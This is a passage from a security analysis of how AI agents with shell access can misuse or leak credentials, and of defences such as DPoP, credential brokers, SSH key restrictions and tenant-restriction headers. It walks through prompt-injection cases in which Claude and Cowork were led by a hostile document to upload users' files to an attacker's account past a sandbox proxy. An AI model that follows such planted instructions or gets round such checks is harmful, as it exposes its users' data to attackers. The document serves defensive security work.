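The draft would not close the gap that DPoP leaves in MCP either. The signed fields in its MCP example identify a file server, the general action "tools/call" and a request number, but not which tool the agent called or with what arguments.

Both drafts are individual proposals. Their file names lack the "ietf" that marks a draft adopted by a working group. Ambekar's current version expires on January 24, 2027.

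### Whether MCP has adopted DPoP

As of early December 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no official DPoP extension. Its two listed authorization extensions are for programs that log in without a user and for logins that a company manages centrally.

A DPoP proposal for the Model Context Protocol, SEP-1932, was in review in March 2026, but it was among the topics the project's maintainers were not actively pursuing at the time. By August, the roadmap listed finalising DPoP and promoting its use as part of the planned work on agent identity (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

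Developers who control both the client and the server can use DPoP without waiting for an official extension. *Implement a secure MCP server using OAuth DPoP and Duende identity provider* (damienbod, November 2025) demonstrates an MCP server that requires DPoP tokens and a web application that connects to it, using ordinary OAuth software over HTTP. An official extension would matter most for clients and servers from different companies, which need a shared way to determine when to use DPoP.

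Local servers may eventually be able to use the same method. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) roadmap, last updated on November 16, 2026, includes plans to run HTTP over the direct link between a client and a local server. If that happens, DPoP's HTTP fields would be less of an obstacle, and MCP would have less need for either IETF draft.

The same roadmap assigns DPoP to an Agent Identity working group that was still forming. The next MCP release is due on March 30, 2027, after the maintainers dropped an earlier target of December 2026, and its proposals have to be final by mid-January 2027. The maintainers describe the roadmap as their current thinking, with no firm commitments.

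## Keeping keys and tokens out of the agent's shell

Certificate-bound tokens and DPoP both depend on the client keeping its private key secret, which is difficult for an agent with a shell. When the agent runs a command, the new program normally gets the same rights as the agent, even if the command was prompted by text hidden in a contract the agent read. The program can then read any file and request any signature that the agent can.

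GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the credentials an agent could find when customers run it inside Actions, the company's service for automated build and test jobs. By default, everything in a job shares the same rights, so every process can see the environment variables and configuration files that hold access tokens and keys for MCP servers. An agent that follows an injected instruction could also search login keys, job logs and the operating system's records of running programs. It could then upload what it found or post it in a public comment on GitHub.

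### Copying a key and using it in place

An attacker who copies a key can use it from another machine, even after the session ends, until the key expires or Alder revokes it. An attacker can also use a key without learning its value, by having a program inside the session request a signature from the component that holds the key or send a request through it. This works only while the session is running, and the requests still pass through Alder's network rules and logs.

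Docker's sandboxes, for example, are isolated environments that limit which files and networks an agent can reach. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the private keys for logging in to other machines stay outside the sandbox. Programs inside can request signatures made with those keys, but they can't read or copy them.

Preventing keys from being copied is worthwhile because a copied key can give an attacker weeks of access from anywhere. It does much less against an attacker who wants one folder, because the agent can leak or delete that folder with a single request, sent in seconds.

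### The precedent in browser applications

Web developers have faced this problem for years. Many web applications run as scripts in the user's browser and hold OAuth tokens there. If an attacker gets a hostile script into the page, it has the same privileges as the application's own code, and it can disable defences that the application runs. Parecki, De Ryck and Waite, in *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications*, which the IETF has published as a Best Current Practice, describe four attacks:

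1. The script copies the application's current tokens and sends them to the attacker.
2. The script keeps copying tokens, perhaps every ten seconds, so the attacker always has the latest ones. Short token lifetimes don't prevent this.
3. The script ignores the existing tokens and silently starts a new login. If the user is still signed in at the authorization server, the attacker receives new tokens.
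4. The script sends requests from the page, with the application's own credentials attached.

DPoP stops the first two attacks if the script cannot copy the private key. Fett and colleagues acknowledged that it does not stop the last two. Parecki and colleagues know of no practical defence against the third attack for an application that runs entirely in the browser, and they consider it settled that an application cannot prevent the fourth.

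The comparison with agents is close but imperfect. The silent login depends on the user's session in the same browser, which an agent in its own sandbox usually can't reach. An agent on a developer's laptop might reach it, because browsers keep session cookies in files. A shell can also do more than a browser script in some ways, because browsers restrict what a script from one site can do to another site.

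The three designs that Parecki and colleagues compare have rough equivalents among agents:

| Browser design | What hostile code can do | Similar arrangement for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A backend server holds every token and forwards each request | Send requests through the backend | A broker outside the sandbox adds the credential |
| A backend holds the refresh token and gives the page access tokens | Also copy access tokens | A local service gives the shell short-lived tokens |
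| The page holds every token | Also copy refresh tokens and start new logins | The agent keeps its own tokens |

Parecki and colleagues strongly recommend the backend that forwards each request for business applications and any that handle personal data. A hostile script can still misuse the application, but they regard this as less serious than token theft because the attacker has to work within the application's restrictions. The backend must also check each request's destination against a list of approved services. Otherwise, an attacker could make it send the user's token to the attacker's own server.

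### Google's Agent Identity

Google's Agent Identity is a well-documented example of sender-constrained tokens for agents. Google uses SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, to give each agent on its platform a unique name and a certificate. According to Google Cloud, each certificate is valid for 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically.

Hemrajani announced in *What's new in IAM*, at Google's 2026 Cloud Next conference, that Agent Identity was generally available for Agent Runtime, a Google service for hosting agents. An older Google page had recommended it only for testing. Several related features were still in preview at the time, including Context-Aware Access for agents, which checks the tokens. Agent Identity now also works with Cloud Run, which runs customers' software in containers (isolated packages that include the files a program needs).

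Companies can route an agent's traffic through Google's Agent Gateway, which controls what the agent may contact. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes how the credentials then work:

1. When a company deploys an agent, Google creates a key pair for it in an "identity pool". The agent also receives a certificate and an access token bound to that certificate. The token contains an encrypted authorization DPoP proof.
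2. The agent connects to the gateway with mutual TLS. Context-Aware Access checks that the agent is using mutual TLS and a certificate-bound token.
3. The gateway checks whether the agent has permission to use the resource it has requested.
4. The mutual TLS connection ends at the gateway, so the gateway obtains a second proof, the resource DPoP proof, and passes it to the Google service.
5. Context-Aware Access verifies that the same private key in the identity pool produced both proofs, and then allows the request.

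Without the gateway, the agent connects directly to Google's services with mutual TLS, and no DPoP proof is needed.

In DPoP as Fett and colleagues define it, the client signs a new proof for each request. Here, Google's systems manage the key and generate both proofs. Shell commands run in the agent's container therefore probably can't copy the key, but they can be used without it to make any request the agent has permission to make, because the gateway obtains the proof.

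The certificate's private key is easier to reach. According to Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents*, the key is in a file inside the Cloud Run container, next to the certificate, and the sample agent code reads both files. A shell with the agent's permissions could therefore read them too. It could also get new access tokens from the metadata server, an internal address that supplies credentials to programs in the container.

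Google Cloud states that nobody can replay certificate-bound tokens outside their trusted runtime environment, which is true if a thief has only the token. If the thief has also copied the key file, mutual TLS alone would not detect that the connection came from somewhere else. Other checks might, since Hemrajani lists network address and location among the signals that Context-Aware Access can consider. The thief would also have limited time, because the certificate lasts at most a day and the documented way to get a new token works from inside the container.

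Agent Identity therefore protects Alder if a token leaks into a log or reaches a dishonest service. Google also intends it to keep different customers' credentials separate on Agent Runtime. But it offers little protection against a program that Alder's own agent runs.

It doesn't separate sessions either, because the identity belongs to the deployed agent. If the storage company deployed one agent for both Alder and Birch, a token issued in Alder's session would also work in Birch's. The company would need to deploy a separate agent for each tenant, or use separate user credentials and select the right ones for each session.

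On Cloud Run, one agent can call another with an unbound identity token, which is limited only by audience. Google Cloud calls this the default mechanism, although its Python library requests a bound token whenever certificates are present. Code inside the container can request either kind, so a receiving service must reject unbound tokens to get the stronger protection.

Companies can also turn off access token binding by setting an environment variable when they deploy the agent. Google suggests this only for rare cases, such as agents that need to share a token or can't log in with a bound one, and warns that opting out leaves the tokens open to theft and replay. Companies should review this setting like any other security exception and confirm that programs inside the container can't change it.

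Google's bound access tokens work only with Google's own services. For outside services, the agent uses the auth manager, a component that stores API keys and OAuth tokens. Under an older Google Cloud method, the agent's code fetched an API key from storage into its own memory. With the auth manager, Google still describes the agent as retrieving stored credentials. If the agent receives the actual credential, its shell may be able to read it, however securely Google stores the original.

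### Credential brokers

A credential broker keeps the secret outside the sandbox and adds it to outgoing requests. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company adopted this design for its hosted agent service. In an early version, the model's code ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment. An attacker with those credentials could start new sessions without the original restrictions.

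Anthropic considered giving the agent narrower tokens but decided this relied too much on guessing what a model could not do with limited access. It moved the credentials out of the sandbox instead. When the agent calls an MCP tool, a proxy receives a token associated with the session, fetches the matching credential from a vault and calls the outside service.

For code repositories, Anthropic instead uses the repository's access token to set up the sandbox's local connection to it. The company says that the agent never handles the token, but does not explain what would stop a shell from reading it in the connection settings.

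Many command-line programs expect to find an API key in an environment variable. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* provides for them with a placeholder. For Alder, it would work like this:

1. Alder stores its file-service key in a vault and lists the file service's address as the only permitted destination.
2. Alder names that vault when it starts the session.
3. The sandbox receives an environment variable that contains a meaningless placeholder.
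4. The agent's program includes the placeholder in a request to the file service.
5. As the request leaves, Anthropic replaces the placeholder with the real key.

If an injected instruction made the agent send the variable to another server, that server would receive only the placeholder. This protection works only if Alder configures it properly. Anthropic also allows an unrestricted list of destinations, though it strongly advises against one. By default, it replaces placeholders in both the headers and the body of a request. Replacing them only in the headers is safer because agents often build the body from material they have read.

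The method fails when a program calculates something from the secret before sending the request. For example, a program that signs its requests to AWS would sign with the placeholder, and AWS would reject the signature. DPoP would have the same problem if the client's private key were a placeholder, so the broker would have to sign the proofs itself.

Secrets can also enter the sandbox in a response. If a program exchanges its stored secret for a temporary token, the token arrives in readable form. Anthropic recommends making the exchange outside the sandbox and storing the token in the vault.

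Docker tries to catch some of these cases. When its proxy has inserted a custom secret into a request, it searches the response for the secret and masks any copy, including several encoded forms. Docker warns that the filter can miss a secret that a service has split between two fields or sent over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open for messages in both directions. The filter would also miss a new token that the service had just created.

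#### Choosing the right tenant's secret

A broker can keep a secret safe and still use it for the wrong tenant. Anthropic lets a session use several vaults, and if more than one has a credential for the same MCP server, the broker uses the first match. If Alder's session listed Birch's vault first, the broker would send Alder's contracts to Birch's account.

Docker makes stored service secrets available to every local sandbox by default, although users can limit a secret to a single sandbox. The default is convenient for someone with one account, but a company that works for several tenants should give each session access only to its own tenant's vault or secrets.

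#### What a shell can do through a broker

A broker mainly prevents credentials from being copied. GitHub keeps the credentials for AI models in a proxy and those for MCP servers in a separate gateway, and the agent runs in a container without either set. But GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that the proxy "should not be treated as a separate caller-authentication boundary" for code already in the agent's container, so any program the agent starts can use the proxy. Parecki and colleagues reached the same conclusion about browsers, where an outside component that attaches the token "will also augment the attacker's request".

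Brokers therefore need rules about what each credential may do. Anthropic sends all outgoing traffic from its agent in Slack, a workplace messaging service, through a proxy. If a request matches a credential's rule, the proxy adds that credential. If no rule matches but the destination is on a list of permitted sites, the proxy sends the request without a stored credential. It blocks all other requests. Administrators can limit a credential to one part of a service or to read-only access.

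GitHub goes further by delaying changes until the agent has finished. While it is running, the agent can read from GitHub but can only propose changes. Software then checks the type, number and content of the proposed changes. For example, it might allow at most three proposed code changes per run. A separate job with write permission makes the changes that pass.

This would limit an attack that needs no stolen secret, in which the agent floods a project with useless reports. It suits work that can wait until the end of a run. An agent that must save a file before starting the next step would need a different arrangement.

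GitHub also had to compromise on isolation. Coding agents need compilers and other tools, and reproducing them all in a separate container would have been complicated. GitHub instead gives the agent a mostly read-only view of the host machine's files and covers selected locations with empty folders. Any secret in a location GitHub missed would still be readable.

Most of the evidence about brokers comes from the companies that build them, but Pluto Security, a security firm, tested Anthropic's hosted agents. It found that the network controls worked well once enabled, which supports Anthropic's claims about them, but that the default setting allowed unrestricted internet access. It also found that the sandbox could reach some of Anthropic's own systems that were not on the customer's list of permitted destinations.

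#### The broker as a target

Collecting credentials in one place makes that place attractive to attackers. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, software that passes companies' requests to AI providers and holds the keys for those providers. Hartman reports that the attackers stole cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and that this affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities.

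In an IETF draft, Hartman proposes a broker that would reduce this risk by dividing the work between two components. One decides whether to approve a request but has no access to credentials. The other issues credentials but needs a signed approval from the first. An attacker who broke into only one of them could not obtain credentials at will.

In Hartman's design, the agent receives a temporary credential that DPoP binds to its identity, such as a token that can only read performance data and expires after 60 seconds. The short lifetime gives an attacker little time, but the agent still needs access to a DPoP key. If the agent's shell could copy both the token and the key, an attacker could use them elsewhere until the token expired. The broker would also plant decoy credentials and cut off any agent that tried to use one.

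### Keys held in hardware

Keeping the private key in a security chip prevents copying even if an attacker can read every file on the machine. A key that software labels "non-exportable" may have less protection. Parecki and colleagues point out that browsers can refuse to give such a key to a script while still storing it in a file that malicious software could read.

Keeping a key in a chip does not stop a program on the same machine from using it. Ganesan notes that most desktop operating systems cannot reliably prove which program requested a signature. The chip may therefore be unable to distinguish Alder's agent from a program the agent has started.

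Asking the user to approve each signature helps, but Miller's *SSH agent restriction* explains that an attacker can get around this by timing a request for when the user expects to log in somewhere. When Miller wrote, the confirmation window did not show which server the signature was for. Security keys that require a touch had the same weakness.

### OpenSSH keys that work only with named servers

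Miller's own solution limits where a key can be used, even by a program that can request signatures. It applies to SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to another machine from a command line, which developers also use to access code repositories. OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, includes `ssh-agent`, a program unrelated to AI that holds private keys and signs login requests for other programs.

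Users can also let a remote machine use their `ssh-agent`, which is called forwarding. Attackers have often exploited this by taking control of the remote machine and using the keys to log in elsewhere. OpenSSH 8.9 introduced a way to restrict each key to particular servers. If Alder allowed a key to work only with its code server, a login would proceed as follows:

1. When the employee adds the key to `ssh-agent`, OpenSSH looks up the code server's public key, called its host key, and stores it as a restriction.
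2. When the SSH program connects, the server uses its host key to sign the session identifier, a value specific to that connection.
3. The SSH program passes this signature to `ssh-agent`, which verifies it and records which server is at the other end.
4. The SSH program asks `ssh-agent` to sign the login request, which contains the same session identifier and the user name. In the newer format, it also contains the host key.
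5. `ssh-agent` signs only if the server and user name are allowed for that key.

A shell can still request signatures, but it can't use them to log in to a server that Alder has not approved. According to Miller, an attacker cannot forge the final destination. This makes the restriction unusual, because it limits using a key in place as well as copying it. *PROTOCOL.agent*, the technical description supplied with OpenSSH 10.2, still includes the restriction.

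The restriction controls a request's destination more reliably than its route. If Alder allows a remote machine to use the key, an attacker on that machine can pass the access on to another machine. The attacker can still log in only to the approved destinations, but `ssh-agent` may not correctly identify where the request began.

The feature also works only for logins, because `ssh-agent` must find the destination in whatever it signs, and a signature on a code change has no destination. Docker's sandboxes forward `ssh-agent` partly to let agents sign code changes. A developer who wants that would need a second key without the restriction.

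Older software usually fails safely. An old `ssh-agent` refuses a restricted key rather than loading it without the restrictions. The remote server needs newer software only when the request comes through a forwarded connection. The user's machine must also have a correct record of each server's host key, which takes some maintenance.

Even when the restriction works, it identifies a server, not a tenant. If Alder and Birch keep their code with the same hosting company, they may connect to servers with the same host key. The private key the agent uses then determines which account it enters.

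### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator would apply a similar restriction to web services. It borrows from passkeys, which let people sign in to websites without a password. A passkey is a private key for one site. The browser, not the user, determines which site is requesting a sign-in, so a fake site can't trick someone into using the real site's passkey.

In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator keeps a different key in hardware for each service. The software that runs the agent gets the service's address from the live TLS connection and passes it to the authenticator. The model can request an action but cannot choose which address the signature covers.

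A person sets limits on the agent in advance by signing a mandate with their passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and when the permission expires. Some actions can require a new approval, perhaps on the person's phone, that covers only that action. After the service checks the signature and the mandate, it issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key with DPoP.

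The authenticator signs only for programs it can trace to an agent it launched. This should help against unrelated malicious software on the same machine. It would help less against the agent's own shell, because the commands there come from the agent. Ganesan therefore treats everything the agent starts as untrusted and relies on the mandate to limit the damage.

Nobody has tested the design in practice. Ganesan has not built a full implementation and reports no measurements, and the security analysis is informal. Ganesan judges from incident reports that the authenticator would have blocked three of five past incidents and contained the other two. Someone with administrator rights on the machine could also defeat the check that identifies the requesting program.

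The proposal would not solve the problem of Birch's planted key either. Alder and Birch use the same storage service, so the address would be correct for both. If the service still accepted ordinary API keys, the agent could use Birch's key without involving the authenticator.

### What still works when the agent has a shell

The table below assumes that Alder's agent has followed an injected instruction and can run commands with its normal rights. The table includes only one independent test of a running system, by Pluto Security. The other entries are based on standards, vendors' documents and where each check takes place.

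| Protection | What still holds | What fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| External IDs | AWS still compares the ID with Alder's policy, and the vendor's software supplies it | If the vendor's own agent has a shell and the vendor's AWS credentials, it can send any customer's ID that it has read | AWS's documentation; no test with a shell agent |
| Audience limits | A service that checks the audience rejects tokens meant for another service | The agent can give away a bearer token, which then works at the intended service; a token for Birch's account also passes | The MCP authorization rules; no test with a shell agent |
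| Certificate-bound tokens | A copied token is useless without the private key | The shell can use the key, and can copy it if it is in a readable file | RFC 8705; Google Cloud documents such a file on Cloud Run |
| DPoP | A copied token is useless without the private key or a usable proof | The shell can request proofs if the agent can; if it can start a new login, it can bind new tokens to another key | RFC 9449; Parecki and colleagues on the same problem in browsers |
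| Credential brokers | The shell cannot read a secret that stays outside the sandbox | The shell can send requests through the broker, and can read new tokens that services return | Documents from GitHub, Anthropic and Docker; Pluto Security tested Anthropic's network controls |

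## Refusing credentials that were not issued to the session

Most of the protections in that table safeguard Alder's own credentials and do little when the agent uses the key Birch planted. A credential broker helps only if it also refuses requests to which the agent has added a key.

### Files that went to an attacker's Claude account

Researchers demonstrated this failure twice in products built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude can run code in a sandbox, and that code could contact Anthropic's API, which includes a file storage service.

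SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* describes an attack that began when a user asked Claude to analyse a document from the attacker. Instructions in the document led Claude to collect the user's data and upload it to the attacker's account, up to 30 MB at a time, using a key the attacker had supplied. The attack needed network access, which Anthropic switched on by default for some plans. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported the problem to Anthropic on October 25, 2025.

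Anthropic closed the report, saying this was a model-safety issue and not a security vulnerability. After Rehberger published the findings, Anthropic corrected itself and said such data theft was in scope for its reporting programme.

The first answer was partly right, because Claude followed an outsider's instructions, and that is a model-safety problem nobody has fully solved. But the network controls then let through a request with a stranger's key, which engineers could fix without changing the model.

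Press accounts disagree about which product Rehberger tested. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) places the October finding in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* places it in the Claude.ai chat service. The Decoder is probably right. SecurityWeek describes the sandbox as Claude's "Code Interpreter", a name easily confused with Claude Code.

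In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, an agent for office work that can read a folder on the user's computer. Two days later PromptArmor, an AI security firm, showed that the same kind of upload worked in Cowork and required no approval. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) linked to the firm's report on January 14, 81 days after Rehberger's report. PromptArmor first used Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model, then succeeded with Opus 4.5, its most capable at the time.

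Anthropic at first stressed that users should watch for suspicious behaviour. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that by January 16 the company had confirmed that it would change how Cowork's virtual machine interacted with the API. Cowork runs its code inside this virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer.

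Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* later explained that code in the virtual machine could contact only addresses on an approved list, and an egress proxy checked each request against it. The list had to include Anthropic's API, because Cowork cannot work without it. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly," but the data was still exfiltrated because the upload went to that approved address and the proxy let it through.

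Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function at that address, which in this case included uploading files to any Anthropic account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* draws the same lesson. Any service that many customers share at one address has the same problem. If Alder puts the storage service on its approved list, it also approves Birch's account there.

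### How the repaired proxy works

Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine, in front of its own API. A request now goes through these steps:

1. The virtual machine receives a token for the session, with fewer rights than the user's own credentials. Those stay in the protected store on the user's computer.
2. A program in the virtual machine sends a request to Anthropic's API.
3. The proxy intercepts the request and reads the credential in it.
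4. If the credential is the session's own token, the proxy passes the request on. If it is anything else, including a valid key for another account, the proxy rejects the request.

The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic can revoke the session token without affecting the user's other credentials.

An injected instruction might still make Claude upload a file. But the upload would have to use the session token, so the file would end up in the user's own account, where the attacker could not collect it. The proxy only has to check the request's credential against one token, so it does not need to detect attacks or infer what the user meant.

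The repair covers only traffic from the virtual machine to Anthropic's API. Any other shared service on the approved list needs its own check. Anthropic runs local MCP servers outside the virtual machine, like other software on the user's computer, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

The proxy's location also matters because it runs on the same machine as the code it controls. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Cowork and says that two would keep working if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine, because they run outside that machine's operating system. It doesn't say whether the new proxy would too, but a proxy inside the machine probably depends on the agent's code having only ordinary rights there.

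Anthropic also learned from the case to be wary of security software that a company builds for itself. The standard virtual machine held, but Anthropic's own proxy failed. The fix is another custom proxy, so the same warning applies to it, and Anthropic is the only source for how well it works.

Nor would such a proxy catch login cross-site request forgery, after which Birch's token is already the session's own.

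### Why proof of possession does not identify the tenant

Sender-constrained tokens seem like a natural remedy because the attacker's key in the Claude case was a bearer credential. If the service accepted only tokens bound to a private key, a credential copied into a document would no longer be enough to authenticate a request.

As with Token Binding, though, Birch's owner can supply the private key along with the token. Certificate-bound tokens and DPoP rely on the rightful holder to guard the key because a leak would normally harm that holder, but here the holder benefits from sharing it.

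The difference is easier to see when the three possible checks stand side by side:

```
possession:  thumbprint of the key that signed  =  thumbprint in the token
tenant:      tenant the credential belongs to   ∈  tenants Alder permits
session:     credential in the request          =  credential issued to the session
```

Both values in the possession check come from whoever prepared the token and the key, so they match even if that was Birch's owner. In the other two checks, Alder's side supplies the value on the right, so Birch's credential can fail to match it.

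The checks also see different requests. Suppose that the file service requires proof of possession, and that Alder applies one of the other rules to its outgoing traffic:

| Request | Possession check | Tenant rule | Session rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's session uses its own token | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A thief elsewhere sends a copy of that token without the key | Fails | Never sees the request | Never sees the request |
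| Alder's session uses another Alder employee's token and key | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Alder's session uses Birch's token and key | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Alder therefore needs a possession check to guard against theft and one of the other rules to guard against a planted credential. A rule on Alder's outgoing traffic cannot stop the thief, because the thief's requests never cross Alder's network.

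A key could help against Birch if a component on Alder's side kept a record of the key the session was supposed to use and rejected all others. The protection would then come from that record, so the component could do the same with an ordinary bearer token, which is how Anthropic's repair works.

### The AWS identity perimeter

Companies had this problem long before they used agents. In a blog post on protecting company data, AWS describes developers who bring personal credentials to the company network and use them to copy company data into their own AWS accounts. An agent that has read Birch's key can copy another tenant's data into Birch's account by mistake.

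AWS addresses this with part of a data perimeter, which *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* defines as a set of broad rules under which only trusted identities use trusted resources from expected networks. It lists six objectives. Four attach rules to the company's own identities or resources, so they have no effect when Birch's key writes to Birch's storage, since neither belongs to Alder. The other two apply here because they attach rules to the network. One lets only trusted identities send requests from the network, and the other lets those requests reach only trusted resources.

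A company can run programs on a private network inside AWS, called a virtual private cloud or VPC. A VPC endpoint is a private connection from that network to an AWS service, and the company can attach a policy to it. Adapted for Alder, AWS's example would look like this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "OnlyAlderIdentities",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": "*",
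      "Action": "*",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-alder12345" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ServicesWorkingForAlder",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": "*",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "Bool": { "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "true" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The lines do the following:

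| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `Version` | Identifies the edition of AWS's policy language |
| `Sid` | Labels the statement for human readers |
| `Effect` | Lets matching requests through the endpoint, without giving anybody a permission they lacked |
| `Principal` | Covers every identity, so the condition has to do the selecting |
| `Action` | Covers every operation |
| `Resource` | Covers everything the service stores, whoever owns it |
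| `StringEquals` | Requires an exact match |
| `aws:PrincipalOrgID` | Stands for the organisation that the requesting identity belongs to, which must be Alder's |
| `Bool` and `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService` | Admit AWS services that use identities of their own |

If Alder's agent sends a request with Birch's key, AWS finds that the identity behind the key belongs to another organisation, so the first statement does not match. Birch is not an AWS service either, so no statement allows the request, and the endpoint refuses it. The agent cannot claim a different organisation, because AWS determines the organisation from the credential.

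Birch's account might not belong to any organisation, and then the value would be missing. AWS lets policy writers add `IfExists` to a test so that a missing value counts as a match. The AWS example deliberately omits `IfExists`, so a request with no organisation fails.

The identity condition still allows one of Alder's own identities to write to someone else's storage. AWS addresses this under the other network objective with a similar condition, `aws:ResourceOrgID`, which checks who owns the storage. Alder would need both conditions to control who sends a request and where the data goes.

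#### Exceptions and other routes

Companies need exceptions to this policy. For example, a business partner may give Alder a presigned URL, a web address that carries the partner's authority to upload or download a file. AWS treats the partner as the requester, so the policy would block the request. AWS's example exception is limited to the partner's account, the permitted operation and the storage bucket. A broader exception would also allow requests made with planted credentials from that account.

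Some legitimate requests carry no credential. For example, Amazon Linux downloads security patches from storage that AWS owns, and a company has to allow those downloads separately.

The policy applies only to traffic that goes through the endpoint, and AWS services also have public addresses. AWS advises companies to route requests through the endpoint and warns that requests to another AWS region may need a further control. An office network needs a private link to AWS before the policy can cover it. The policy restricts an agent with a shell only if the network offers no other way to reach AWS. It does not restrict an agent on a developer's laptop with an ordinary internet connection.

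### Headers that name the permitted tenants

Many services outside AWS let a customer achieve something similar with a header. The customer's proxy adds the names of the permitted tenants to each outgoing request, and the service refuses any request that comes from a different tenant. Anthropic sets out the logic plainly in its instructions for Claude for Government, a version of Claude for public agencies:

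- If the header is present and lists the user's tenant, the request goes ahead as usual.
- If the header is present and does not list the user's tenant, the server refuses the request.
- If there is no header, there is no restriction.

The header can only narrow access. Naming a tenant in it gives nobody a right to enter that tenant.

An agent with a shell can write its own headers, so the proxy must remove any copy of this header the agent sends and then set the right one. Anthropic warns that a proxy that only adds its own copy will seem to work in normal use. A client that sends its own header may then bypass the restriction, depending on how the proxy combines the two. Google Cloud's *Configure organization restrictions* likewise tells administrators to override any value a user supplies.

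Five large providers use these headers:

| Service | Header | What the value identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra | `sec-Restrict-Tenant-Access-Policy` | The customer's tenant and a policy stored at Microsoft |
| Google Cloud | `X-Goog-Allowed-Resources` | Organisations whose resources the request may use |
| GitHub | `sec-GitHub-allowed-enterprise` | Up to 20 enterprises |
| ChatGPT | `ChatGPT-Allowed-Workspace-Id` | One or more workspaces |
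| Claude | `anthropic-allowed-org-ids` | Up to 500 organisations |

The headers look alike, but they differ a good deal in what they would do about a planted credential.

#### Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* applies the rule to the website, the desktop application, API keys and OAuth tokens. A company proxy that added this header would therefore have stopped the upload in the Claude case, because the attacker's key belonged to an organisation not on the list and Anthropic's server would have refused it with a 403 error.

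OpenAI's header covers less. *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* tells customers to apply the header only to requests for chatgpt.com, and describes it as a way to control which workspaces people can open after they log in. The document does not mention API keys, so a company worried about a planted key for OpenAI's API shouldn't expect the header to block it. The company also needs a separate rule to block people from using ChatGPT without an account.

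#### GitHub

GitHub's header became generally available in September 2025. GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions with corporate proxies is now generally available* (2025) listed the website and the API as covered. In October, GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises* (2025) also listed requests from git. That matters because agents often use git from a shell. Git can also connect over SSH, which doesn't use HTTP headers, so a company would have to control that route another way.

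Only companies that control their users' accounts through Enterprise Managed Users can use the feature. For some of them, GitHub suggests a version of the service that gives each customer a separate web address. A list of permitted addresses is then enough to separate one customer's traffic from everyone else's. Cowork's original proxy would have worked if each Anthropic customer had had its own address.

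#### Google Cloud

Google Cloud checks the resource instead of the identity. Stingaciu and Nandigam (2023), in *Introducing Organization Restrictions, a new way to keep threat actors out*, describe an attacker who creates an organisation on Google Cloud and gives a company's employees access to it, hoping that one of them will upload something there by mistake. The employee would be using a legitimate identity, so checking identities alone would not stop the upload. Google's servers refuse access to any resource outside a list of permitted organisations.

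A planted key would fail in the same way, because Birch's key would lead to Birch's storage, and Birch's organisation would not be on the list.

Administrators can choose between a strict setting and one that allows reading from outside storage. The strict setting can break ordinary websites, because many keep their images and other files in public Google storage. The looser setting still restricts uploads.

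#### Microsoft Entra

Microsoft distinguishes a user's sign-in from a program's later use of the resulting token. Its *Set up tenant restrictions v2* says that a header from a company proxy protects only the sign-in. A planted token comes from an earlier sign-in somewhere else, so this protection would not apply to it.

Microsoft has a further protection, still in preview, against tokens brought in from outside, and it doesn't require a company proxy. Administrators can make each Windows device signal the policy, which covers access to SharePoint, Exchange and Microsoft Graph, the main interface to Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft's Global Secure Access, which routes a company's traffic through Microsoft's network, offers similar protection for Microsoft Graph. Microsoft says that a Graph token obtained on another device then can't be used from the company's devices.

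The server appears to refuse a request when the policy header is present but the token lacks a particular claim, judging by an error message that Microsoft tells administrators to look for. Presumably, only tokens issued under the company's policy contain that claim.

Both versions have gaps that matter to an agent. The Windows version protects only programs that use Windows' own networking software, and Microsoft advises companies to block unsupported programs, including Chrome, Firefox and PowerShell. Neither version covers a Microsoft token that someone brings in from another machine and uses at another company's service, such as Slack.

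#### The cost of decrypting traffic

A proxy must decrypt an encrypted request before it can add a header, so every provider in the table that relies on a company proxy needs one that can inspect encrypted traffic. Many companies already have one. Entra Diff's *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that Microsoft's own traffic service can add the headers for ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub.

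Inspection requires a company to add its proxy's certificate to each device before ChatGPT's desktop and phone applications will work, because they accept only certain certificates. Inspection can also break certificate-bound tokens, so DPoP is a better choice for a company that wants both tenant headers and protection against token theft at the same service.

### What a server can know about a request

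Anthropic says that it put its check in the virtual machine because a credential's origin can be determined only there, and that to the server a Cowork request is "indistinguishable from any other API client".

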